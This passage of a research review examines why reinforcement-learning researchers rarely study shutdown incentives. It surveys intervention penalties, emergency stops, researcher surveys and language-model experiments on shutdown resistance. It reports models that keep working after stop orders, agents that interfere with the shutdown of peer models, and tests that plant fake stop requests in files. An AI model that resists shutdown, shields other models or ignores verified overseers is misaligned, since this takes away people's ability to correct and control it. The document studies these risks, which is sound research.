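Newer work still uses interventions as penalties. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalizes several steps before each takeover, the last one most heavily, and counts only the first few takeovers in an episode so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives most of the supervision to a second learning agent, which decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control. A human can take over as a last resort.

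Researchers also treat a falling rate of interventions as progress. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) plots it beside the success rate. A lander that hovers forever looks as good as one that lands if the intervention rate is the only measure. People also intervene for reasons other than preventing harm. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks and tended to step in when the robot stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's own choice only 52% to 70% of the time. A robot that learned to avoid these people's interventions might mainly learn to keep moving.

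### Emergency stops and backup controllers

*Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) looks more like research on the off-switch. It studies emergency stops, including "large red buttons" that a supervisor presses when a robot strays. A stop ends the episode with no further reward. Because all rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, no outcome can be worse than this, and the paper calls it "the maximum penalty".

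The stops are meant to save time. A robot crossing a cluttered room doesn't need to explore the room next door, so stopping it at the door leaves it less to learn. The researchers prove that this lowers performance only slightly if the stops cover only places where an expert rarely goes. If the expert has at most a 1% chance of entering the forbidden area during a 100-step episode, the best policy under the stops scores at most 1 point below the expert, out of a possible 100. In their experiments, stops often made learning many times faster.

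The robot can influence the stop through where it goes, but it has no action that affects the button. If it had one, the incentive to use it would be large, because the stop takes away all the reward the robot could still earn. Researchers could add such an action in a few lines of code, but it would serve no purpose in a paper about exploring less.

Pronovost, Srinivasa and colleagues later measured part of this incentive. They set the penalty for interventions to zero, so their lander should have kept its earlier policy, but they still recorded each emergency stop as the end of the episode. The lander learned to avoid interventions anyway, and its success rate collapsed. They conclude that early endings alone are enough to make an agent avoid interventions "at all costs". They solve this by recording the stop as a time-out, as Pardo and colleagues recommend. They then restore the penalty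 of 1, so the lander still tries to avoid being stopped, but no longer at the expense of its task.

This experiment is the closest of these to research on shutdown. A supervisor can stop the agent, the agent learns to avoid being stopped, and Pronovost and colleagues make a change that removes part of its reason for doing so. They made the change because early endings alter the rules of the environment and overwhelm the earlier policy, not because they wanted the agent to accept being stopped.

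Research on robustness to altered actions leads away from that goal, because it trains agents to do well even when noise, a fault or an adversary changes some of their actions. A robust agent has to expect these changes and plan for them. In the two-room example, a robust robot would stay in room 1, whereas safe interruptibility requires it to keep crossing. Modified-action MDPs can describe both aims, but an agent can't satisfy both for the same interruption.

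Engineers also use run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complicated one gets close to a limit. *SafeExplorer* (2026) applies a similar idea during training, where a recovery policy takes over when the learning agent leaves a safe region. The agent left that region between 2.1 and 4.2 times less often than one trained without a component of the method. The recovery policy also rescued a simulated four-legged robot in 91% of cases instead of 70%. The agent learned to need its backup less, which is desirable as long as it does so by staying safe. Counting takeovers would not reveal an agent that had learned to stop the backup from detecting when it left the safe region.

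Outside machine learning, the people who press a stop button cause more difficulty than the machine does. Perez explains that stopping an escalator abruptly can injure riders, so London's railway byelaws set a fine for doing so without reasonable cause. Boston's transit authority instead ran a campaign urging riders to use the buttons. In July 2026, a Massachusetts escalator that had already trapped a man trapped a second rider, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. An escalator can't gain by staying on because it has no objective, so its engineers have never needed a theory of shutdown incentives.

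### How much of the gap is vocabulary?

Reinforcement learning researchers do study part of the same problem under other names. Researchers with no stated interest in catastrophic risk have calculated shutdown incentives, measured their effects and found ways to remove them, and a search for "corrigibility" would find none of this work. Anyone who wants to make a learning agent accept shutdown should know about survival bias and partial-episode bootstrapping.

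But the overlap is mostly in the mathematics of how episodes end. In the models of Luo, Ainsworth and Pronovost, no action disables the supervisor's control, so the central question of the off-switch game, whether an agent will leave its off switch working, can't arise. Several of these lines of work also treat a stop as evidence of failure, and so aim to make agents avoid being stopped. That is reasonable for a robot arm, but it would be a bad way to train a system that could reach its own off switch, because the system might learn to disable it.

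| Line of work | Is the agent's ending or modification in the model? | Can the agent influence it? | Does anyone measure or remove the incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game, for comparison | Yes, shutdown | Yes, including by disabling the switch | Both, under stated conditions |
| Survival bias in imitation learning | Yes, the end of the episode | Yes, by not finishing | Both, as a fault in the reward |
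| Time limits | Yes, the time-out | No | Researchers measure the effect on learning and correct it |
| Survival bonuses in locomotion | Yes, a fall | Yes, by staying upright | Designers create it on purpose and sometimes measure it |
| Safe RL with constraints | Sometimes, as a failure | Yes, by avoiding failure | Some methods strengthen it |
| Learning from interventions | Yes, a takeover | Yes, through its behavior | RLIF creates it on purpose; researchers track the intervention rate |
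| Robustness to altered actions | Changed actions, not usually an ending | Partly, by avoiding places where changes occur | No; the agent learns to plan around the changes |
| Emergency stops in RL | Yes, a supervisor's stop | Only through the states it visits | Pronovost and colleagues measure it and remove part of it |
| Run-time assurance | Yes, a takeover by a backup | Only through the states it visits | *SafeExplorer* counts takeovers and makes them rarer |
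| Emergency stops on ordinary machines | Yes | No | There is no incentive to measure |

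## Why do reinforcement-learning researchers rarely study shutdown incentives?

RL researchers who work with emergency stops and takeovers have mostly not given the agent any way to disable these controls. Possible explanations include the mathematics they start from, what they know and believe about the problem, and their career incentives. The evidence consists mainly of one survey, one set of interviews and public remarks by a few well-known researchers. No one in the survey or interviews was asked why they don't study off-switches in particular, so most of the evidence is indirect.

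### The standard model of an agent

In a typical MDP, the designer fixes the reward function before learning starts, and the states describe the world outside the agent. The agent's code and hardware are usually not part of the state, so neither the agent nor an operator can change them. Such a model contains no off switch for the agent to jam and no retraining for it to resist, so a researcher who takes the model as given will not run into shutdown incentives by accident.

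Stuart Russell has blamed this way of modeling for years. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces a Facebook thread in which he complained that the standard model of AI "assumes that the objective is fixed and known" and told readers to check the textbook.

Many papers on shutdown begin by changing the reinforcement-learning formalism, as we would expect if the formalism hides the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hid the reward from the robot. Orseau and Armstrong let an operator override the agent's actions, and Langlois and Everitt added a rule for modifying the agent's actions.

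But these changes are easy to make. The parcel robot needed only one extra action, and in the same thread Russell called it "trivial" to build an MDP in which an agent disables the person who might switch it off. RL researchers routinely add costs, hidden information or extra agents to the standard model when they need them. The formalism can explain why researchers don't come across shutdown incentives by chance, but it doesn't explain why those who have heard of the subject still don't study it.

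### The belief that people can always step in

The thread began with a *Scientific American* opinion piece in which Yann LeCun of Facebook and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence alone creates no drive to dominate. A reader objected that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown anyway, because it couldn't make money while switched off. Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others joined in, and The Next Web (2019) reported on the dispute that October.

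In Russell's toy MDP, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the best policy includes pressing the button, however small the chance that she would interfere. If the coffee is worth 1 and she switches the robot off with probability *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p* for leaving her alone and 1 for pressing the button. But pressing is better for every nonzero *p* only if it doesn't reduce the value of the reward. If it delays the coffee by one step and the discount factor is 0.9, the expected reward for pressing falls to 0.9, so pressing is better only when *p* is above 10%.

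Zador objected that attacking people is risky, since they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off-switch. Russell answered that changing the problem does not refute the solution to the original one, and that people should also avoid building a robot nobody can switch off. Zador was right that the toy MDP leaves out most of what would make an attack risky, but by suggesting a force field he conceded that the robot has a reason to protect its switch.

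LeCun gave five replies of his own:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to preserve itself.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. They would also have to be rather incompetent not to include a way of adding safeguards later.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable.
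5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

The reply that a robot has no reason to resist shutdown once it has delivered the coffee is correct if its task then ends, but not if it has to keep making coffee. Physical attacks and police robots would limit what a machine could do to protect itself, but it would still have an incentive to try.

Most of the disagreement concerns safeguards that people add later. LeCun compared a machine without them to a car without brakes. He accepted that nobody can predict every effect of an objective, and concluded that people must be able to update it. He thought this would be easier with machines than with humans, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. Corrigibility researchers study whether the machine would let them. The parcel robot gets 8 for blocking a change to its objective and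 1 for accepting it. LeCun saw that he and Russell might differ here, but he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system both impossible to modify and powerful enough to threaten humanity.

LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook's practice of maximizing clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier, and later called the change an ordinary case of people correcting bad side effects. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system in the first place.

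Two leading RL researchers have since expressed similar confidence that misalignment can be corrected. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict agents that learn mainly from their own experience over many years. The agents' rewards would come from measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results, which a neural network would select and combine to suit the user's goal. User feedback would then adjust this reward function so that it could "identify and correct any misalignment".

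Whether an agent would accept such a correction depends on what it is maximizing. If it maximizes today's combination of measurements, it has the same reason as the parcel robot to prevent a change. Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that the agent's overall objective could instead be human feedback, with the measurements only a means to it. That agent would gain from a better combination, so it would have no reason to block one. But it would also gain from anything else that produced good feedback, including pressuring the user. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on RL agents, raises this objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

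The long lives of these agents would also increase their shutdown incentives. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the parcel robot would lose 99 rather than 9 by shutting down. Silver and Sutton see long horizons as an advantage, because agents could pursue goals such as learning a language or discovering a new material. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they also suggest that constant interaction with the world could make agents safer by helping them learn to recognize unintended consequences and adjust.

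In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver describes an agent that would notice people's distress if it made too many paperclips, and would change what it was doing. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains.

Byrnes says RL researchers already get impressive results without having solved the problem. They train an agent, and if it does something they didn't intend, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He thinks this works well today and will keep working for a while, but he expects it to fail once agents plan well enough to anticipate an engineer's intervention and work around it like any other obstacle. Byrnes himself complains that Silver and Sutton have not thought hard enough about the problem, but the success of this routine may also be one reason researchers trust that they can correct agents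 later. If so, more researchers will probably study shutdown incentives when ordinary debugging visibly stops working.

### What the survey found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which 35% of respondents agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and safety researchers 1.29. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

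The average for academics is close to neutral, so the belief is common among them but far from universal. The average for safety researchers comes from very few people, apparently seven, since all nine averages that Field reports for this group are multiples of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey.

Academics and safety researchers were much closer on whether the incentive exists. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Academics averaged 3.35 on this statement and safety researchers 3.71. In this sample, the two groups differed mainly over whether it would always be possible to switch off a badly behaved AI.

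Field also asked how well respondents knew terms including "instrumental convergence", but the paper reports the answers inconsistently. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of the term. According to a table in the paper, 63% of all respondents and 70% of academics had either never heard of it or only heard of it. If the table is right, the other 37% of respondents knew at least a little about it, so the abstract's figure is too low. Judging by the results section, 21% is probably the share who knew the term well or fairly well. The paper doesn't give the share who had never heard of it.

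Field concludes that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the concern may have come before the knowledge. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name, and more respondents accepted that self-preservation would emerge than knew even a little about instrumental convergence.

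As a more direct test, the survey had respondents read one of four passages and then rate the statements again. One passage was an excerpt from Russell on alignment, and another was a magazine article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This is some evidence against unfamiliarity being the main obstacle. However, only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, and each passage took less than five minutes to read.

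### Interviews from 2022

The survey doesn't separate RL researchers from other academics, but an older set of interviews does. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 were selected at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the other five were recommended. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of those invited replied, which favored friendly people with time to spare or an interest in the payment. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so people were less likely to have signed up because they already cared about it.

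Gates asked the researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and that this is dangerous. Of the 91 who answered, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation. Among the 19 who listed RL as a research interest, 11 did, nearly the same proportion. The most common objections were that designers wouldn't choose an objective with this effect, and that people or other AI systems would monitor the system.

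Three quarters of the sample had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. RL researchers were more likely than others to have heard of alignment, so unfamiliarity is a weak explanation for why they in particular rarely study shutdown incentives. Many of them knew something about the subject, and more than half accepted the argument, at least during the interview.

Changing researchers' beliefs did little to change their research either. When Gates contacted them again about five months later, 42 of the 82 who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 had done anything new in their work as a result. None of the 13 people who had shown some interest in alignment research during the interviews later reported doing anything new.

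These results are rough. One person, who knew what the study was about, sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates skipped some questions when a participant seemed unreceptive. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have changed a great deal since.

### Nothing to fix, and nothing to improve on

The interviewees' reasons for not working on alignment are more informative. Some of those who weren't interested had other priorities or skills, or thought it wasn't their problem to solve. Others wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems first. Nearly all who were interested said they would need to learn more, or lacked a specific research question or an incentive to work on one.

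Well-known skeptics have given the same reason, that the AI systems in question do not exist yet. In the 2019 thread, LeCun wrote that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous system, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". He pointed out that nearly all AI systems at the time were trained in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective, so they could not depart from what they had learned. Byrnes quotes a more recent talk in which Sutton said of threatening AIs, "They don't even exist yet. And already we're worried."

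RL researchers deal with shutdown incentives when these spoil an experiment. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected survival bias because it kept a robot arm from finishing its tasks, and Pronovost and colleagues changed how they recorded emergency stops because their lander had stopped landing. In an environment without an off-switch, the incentive to disable one does no damage, so nobody has to fix it. Byrnes expects companies to keep producing impressive and profitable RL agents for quite a while without any progress on the problem.

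A benchmark for this problem has existed since 2017, which counts against this explanation. Leike and colleagues published a set of mazes that score agents on safe interruptibility and robustness to self-modification. One of the two algorithms they trained learned to press the button that disabled interruptions, yet few RL researchers followed up on the work.

Reinforcement-learning researchers may rarely study shutdown incentives because they usually compete to get more reward. In the mazes used to study shutdown, the score that matters is hidden from the agent and can fall as its reward rises. These mazes contain a button placed there to tempt the agent, and an algorithm that was better at finding reward might only find the button sooner. Such a maze also doesn't show that the behavior would arise anywhere else. A lack of evidence is therefore a more convincing explanation if it refers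 to evidence from systems that people actually use. If that explanation is right, academics will take an interest once such systems resist shutdown, and the language-model experiments of the last two years make it possible to check whether they do.

Theories about academic culture do not explain why few safety researchers study RL agents either. Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the researchers working on the safety of very capable AI now concentrate on language models, and he describes his own work on RL agents as a lonely pursuit. If researchers motivated by safety have also moved to the systems now in wide use, academics may be neglecting RL agents for reasons that have little to do with their attitude to safety.

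### Publications and careers

Several interviewees' answers fit an explanation based on professional rewards. Some researchers would have needed an incentive to change topic, and six people volunteered that the field focuses too much on benchmarks or performance. A doctoral student who chose to study shutdown would find few supervisors who knew the literature, few reviewers who cared about it and no obvious employer outside the safety organizations.

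That last claim is plausible, but nobody has shown that this happens to such students. The main conferences have accepted theoretical work on shutdown, including the power-seeking theorems, which appeared at NeurIPS twice. They also accept a large and growing number of other safety papers. Interpretability research grew quickly under the same system of rewards, so that system can't discourage safety research in general.

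If career concerns were the main obstacle, researchers with permanent posts would be freer than students to work on shutdown, and new funding would soon attract people. Russell, a senior professor, fits the first prediction, but one example is weak evidence. A proper test would compare the acceptance rates and later jobs of people who wrote about shutdown with those of similar people who didn't. Neither Field nor Gates collected such data.

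### Science fiction and a disputed movement

Some researchers may avoid studying shutdown incentives because they associate the subject with films about killer robots. LeCun and Zador called their article "Don't fear the Terminator", and Zador wrote in the thread that a focus on killer robots distracts from much more serious issues. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another thought the pressing danger was unethical corporations, not an evil AI. The parcel robot isn't conscious and doesn't hate anyone, but researchers who think of films when they hear about off-switches might never calculate its incentive to avoid shutdown.

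Another objection is to the people who made AI safety prominent. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that much of the movement's intellectual ancestry goes back to early twentieth-century eugenics. As Silva summarizes their case, it runs through seven overlapping ideologies that they call the TESCREAL bundle, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies combine a promise of utopia with a threat of apocalypse, and that the threat spurs believers to build superintelligence first instead of deterring them. Silva also cites Ahmed and others, who in 2023 described AI safety as an insular community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and funding sources.

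Someone who accepted this criticism might well not want to write about corrigibility, a term that MIRI introduced. But the criticism doesn't bear on whether the off-switch theorem is correct, and it can't explain much about the years before 2024 unless similar opinions were already common. The critics are mostly concerned with discrimination and other present harms, which most RL researchers don't study either.

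Field's respondents showed little general hostility to safety research. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. People who dislike the subject may have ignored the survey, so the true figures could be less favorable. Still, there is no direct evidence that RL researchers avoid studying shutdown for fear of being associated with certain people, so this explanation remains a conjecture. If it were correct, we would expect some of them to study the same problem under a more neutral name. Researchers had ordinary engineering reasons for working on survival bias, which seems to fit that pattern, and nothing suggests that they were avoiding a word.

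### Doubt about the problem itself

Some researchers know the argument and think it is wrong or badly posed. LeCun wrote in the 2019 thread that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He also argued that goals an agent adopts only as a means to something else influence behavior much less than built-in goals. As evidence, he said that orangutans, which are not social animals, show no urge to dominate.

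Russell thought his argument didn't depend on how a future system would work. It applies to any system that optimizes a fixed, known objective, and it becomes more worrying as such systems improve. LeCun replied that existing systems didn't optimize anything after training. Turner later had a related doubt about his own theorems, and Thorstad has since argued that the case for a shutdown problem needs many more assumptions and much more evidence.

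Bengio thought the two sides disagreed about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people can fix badly specified objectives, while Russell was not. If so, LeCun's position is a considered judgment about priorities, and anyone who holds it has a good reason to work on something else.

It is unclear how many RL researchers doubt the shutdown argument. In Gates's interviews, 8 of the 19 researchers interested in RL never called the argument valid, though some were hearing it for the first time. Across the whole sample, people who had heard of alignment were more likely to accept the argument than people who hadn't. One might expect the opposite if most of the skepticism came from careful study, but people who find the argument convincing may also be more likely to remember hearing of alignment.

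If researchers had considered the argument and doubted it, some should also have published rebuttals, since showing that a well-known argument fails is a respectable contribution. Philosophers have written several. Orseau and Armstrong presented their idealized agent partly as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom, but they both worked on AI safety themselves. LeCun and Zador made their case in a magazine and a comment thread, so people who read only technical papers would miss it.

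### Weighing the explanations

The evidence best supports a combination of two explanations. Researchers told Gates that they wanted examples from current systems and had other work to do. Prominent figures have also said publicly that the systems in question do not exist or that people will be able to correct them. Researchers who think this way can accept that a shutdown incentive is possible and still see no reason to study it now. This is consistent with the interviews, in which most RL researchers accepted the argument.

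The RL formalism probably helps keep researchers from noticing the question, although the evidence for this is how papers are constructed, not what researchers have said about their choices. Many machine-learning researchers are unfamiliar with the question, but this is less common in RL, and telling researchers about it has had little effect on what they work on. We can mostly only guess at the effects of career rewards and the movement's reputation. Considered doubt certainly explains LeCun's position, but he is not mainly an RL researcher.

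A small study could improve on all this by surveying the few dozen researchers who wrote the RL papers on time limits, survival bias and learning from interventions. They have already calculated or measured something close to a shutdown incentive. The survey could ask whether they knew of the off-switch game when they wrote those papers, and why none of their agents can reach the off switch.

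## Have language-model experiments drawn academic researchers in?

Some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems before they would work on it. Experimenters have since produced examples by giving language models a task, ordering them to stop and counting how often they carry on. Biyani and colleagues list ten earlier experiments on shutdown resistance and related failures of oversight. The oldest dates from December 2024, and five are from 2026. If a lack of evidence kept academics away, results like these should have begun to attract them.

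### An unfinished list of math problems

Much of the discussion concerns an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish put thirteen models through more than 100,000 trials and published the results in 2026 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a general machine-learning journal. Each model worked through a list of math problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

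Thorstad, who doubts the study has much bearing on catastrophes, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer version, which covered shutdowns that interfere with the current task, left Grok 4 at 67%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

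Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results:

| Condition | Share of runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
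| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly ranked above every other instruction, with directions on how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The team also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each under the last three conditions, and neither model resisted. The true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3% given no resistance in 1,000 runs, or about 0.6% given none in 500.

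The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because the DeepMind team counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model looked around first and then let itself be shut down. Some failures were misunderstandings in which Gemini did nothing because it thought staying silent was how to accept shutdown. In 89% of the failures that followed an advance instruction, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

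The DeepMind researchers concluded that the experiment is evidence of a risk of accidents, where neither the user nor the model intends harm, and only weak evidence that models value their own survival. They didn't claim their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs even in their own environment, and they didn't test Grok 4, the model that clear instructions affected least.

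A reader objected in the comments that "ambiguity" misdescribes the result. The reader argued that the models may well recognize that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the researchers replied that a model can work out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing this particular task without having acquired any general tendency to preserve itself. The reader answered that instrumental convergence has always referred to this reasoning.

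The parcel robot example supports the reader's point. The robot has no wish to survive either, yet it resists unless the penalty for disobedience is large enough or its work is already done. An agent with the same incentive could therefore produce all three of the 100% results. Those results are evidence against a desire to stay on for its own sake, which should have shown up when the team threatened Gemini with replacement or gave the order after the task.

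### Models that protect other models

In March 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and three colleagues at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses published *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They tested whether a model would act to keep another model from being switched off, and found that some did, more often when the two had worked together well. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the researchers asked the models to write their reasoning on a scratch pad and told them that nobody would monitor it. In some of the notes, models weighed reporting honestly against the other model's survival. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task instead of acting covertly.

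The theory of shutdown incentives doesn't predict this behavior. The parcel robot would do nothing to save a second robot unless the second robot's parcels counted toward its own reward. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said the apparent loyalty may be imitation, since models learn from text by humans, who tend to protect one another. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thought it more robust to say that models are "just doing weird things" that people should try to understand.

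*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, supports both the main effect and the influence of a good working relationship. It also tests Dickerson's idea by comparing an AI agent facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal. It found no significant difference in how far the models went to protect each. This makes solidarity among machines an unlikely explanation, whereas a model that had learned from human writing to shield colleagues would be expected to treat the two alike.

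Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford then studied groups of agents. Across 17 models, agents interfered with the shutdown of another agent in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which draws on a report by the German technology site Golem.de. The researchers told the agents only to explore their surroundings and gave them no task to complete, so that unfinished work couldn't explain the result.

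The rate of interference rose with the number of agents and with how final the shutdown appeared. It fell when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger, and fell considerably when the environment presented shutdown as routine. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it. Giving the agents an unrelated task had the largest effect and almost ended the interference. This matters for interpreting the 38.3%, because companies normally give deployed agents a task, and agents without one may be the most likely to treat an impending shutdown as the point of the exercise. But the rate rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

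Press accounts have made it unclear what the agents did. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) is an interview with Thilo Hagendorff, who led the Stuttgart work, but its headline is about agents sabotaging their own shutdown. It also reports 38% of runs as 38% of agents. According to etailment, the agents were protecting a partner. That should worry an operator who delegates shutdown to other AI agents, but it doesn't measure how often a model resists its own shutdown.

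### 63,000 requests to stop

The ShutdownMod experiments of October 2026 are the broadest test so far of what agents do when someone tells them to stop. They insert shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. In each test, the model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask whether the request carries the trusted operator's signature. Postponing, refusing, and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

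Biyani and colleagues used 50 software bugs, 50 command-line tasks and 50 real developers' sessions with an AI assistant. They wrote six requests, including a plain order to stop, notice of an emergency elsewhere and a warning about an exhausted budget, and inserted each at ten points in the recording of every task or session. With seven models, that makes 7 × 3 × 50 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests.

The overall rates of non-compliance are all below 4%, but the rates for individual models differ widely. In the table, "signed" means that the model could verify the request, and the last column shows how many of the 32 fake requests stopped the model.

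| Model | Bugs, signed | Bugs, unsigned | Command line, signed | Command line, unsigned | Developer sessions, signed | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 |
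| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 |

Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi account for about nine tenths of the non-compliance with signed requests on the two benchmarks, and for all of it in the developer sessions. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6-Sol almost always stopped, although earlier models from the same two companies were among the most resistant in Palisade's trials. Their developers may have trained the behavior away. But ShutdownMod is also an easier test, because its instructions name a trusted operator and give the model a defined way to stop. The two experiments therefore can't show whether models have improved.

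### Requests without a signature

Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues ran the same six requests as plain text, once per task and request. Without signatures, non-compliance was higher for every model on at least one benchmark. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5 stopped every time when it could check the signature but carried on in 23% of tests when it couldn't. In 77% of the unsigned failures, the model kept working without objecting or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for explicit refusals would have missed most of them.

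Besides a signature, the unsigned runs also lacked a named operator and a reminder that verification was possible, and any of these differences could have made the request easier to overlook. The wording also mattered a great deal. Without signatures, models ignored the budget warning in 20.6% of tests on software bugs and 31.1% on command-line tasks, compared with 0.9% and 3.1% for an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer.

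An agent is sometimes right to ignore a request to stop, because an attacker could hide one in a file the agent reads. To test this, the researchers planted the overseer's emergency halt in spreadsheets, code files and database results. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 planted requests, while Qwen, the model most likely to ignore genuine ones, stopped for none. Each model had only 32 attempts, 20 of them in code files, so the exact ranking means little, but the difference between the extremes is too large to be chance.

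Under the 2015 definition, a corrigible agent accepts correction from its programmers, not from just anyone who can write to a file. An agent that halts for every stranger would get the best score on a test that counted only refusals, and a company whose agents did so would soon have a reason to train them to refuse more often. A signature check gives the agent a way to avoid both refusing its programmers and obeying strangers. Most of the models used the check well enough to bring their refusals close to zero, but Biyani and colleagues included planted requests only in the runs without verification.

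### What the refusals had in common

In the developer sessions, most refusals came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these refusals, which look like the clearest resistance in the data, probably reflect confusion about the controls. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in those sessions, the model agreed to stop and then chose the action for postponing. In another 25.8% it put the task first, and in 8% it described the work as nearly finished. On the software bugs, the model gave no reason in just over half of its non-compliant responses.

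The timing of the request provides some evidence about incentives that doesn't depend on what a model writes about itself. On the software bugs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of the recording to 1.2% for those near the end, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. One would expect this of an agent rewarded for finishing. If a completed repair is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, stopping loses the agent about 3.5 ten steps before the end and 8.1 two steps before the end.

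The command-line tasks don't fit this pattern. Non-compliance there peaked at 4.5% around the middle of the recording and fell to 1.9% at the end. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because its responses expressed suspicion about later requests less often. In the developer sessions, timing made no clear difference to the overall rate. The incentive to finish explains at most part of the behavior on one benchmark.

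Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 for software bugs and 0.98 for command-line tasks, but 0.79 for developer sessions, close to the judges' average of 0.81 for transcripts from real use. By this measure the developer sessions resemble ordinary work, but the tested models may still have recognized them as tests.

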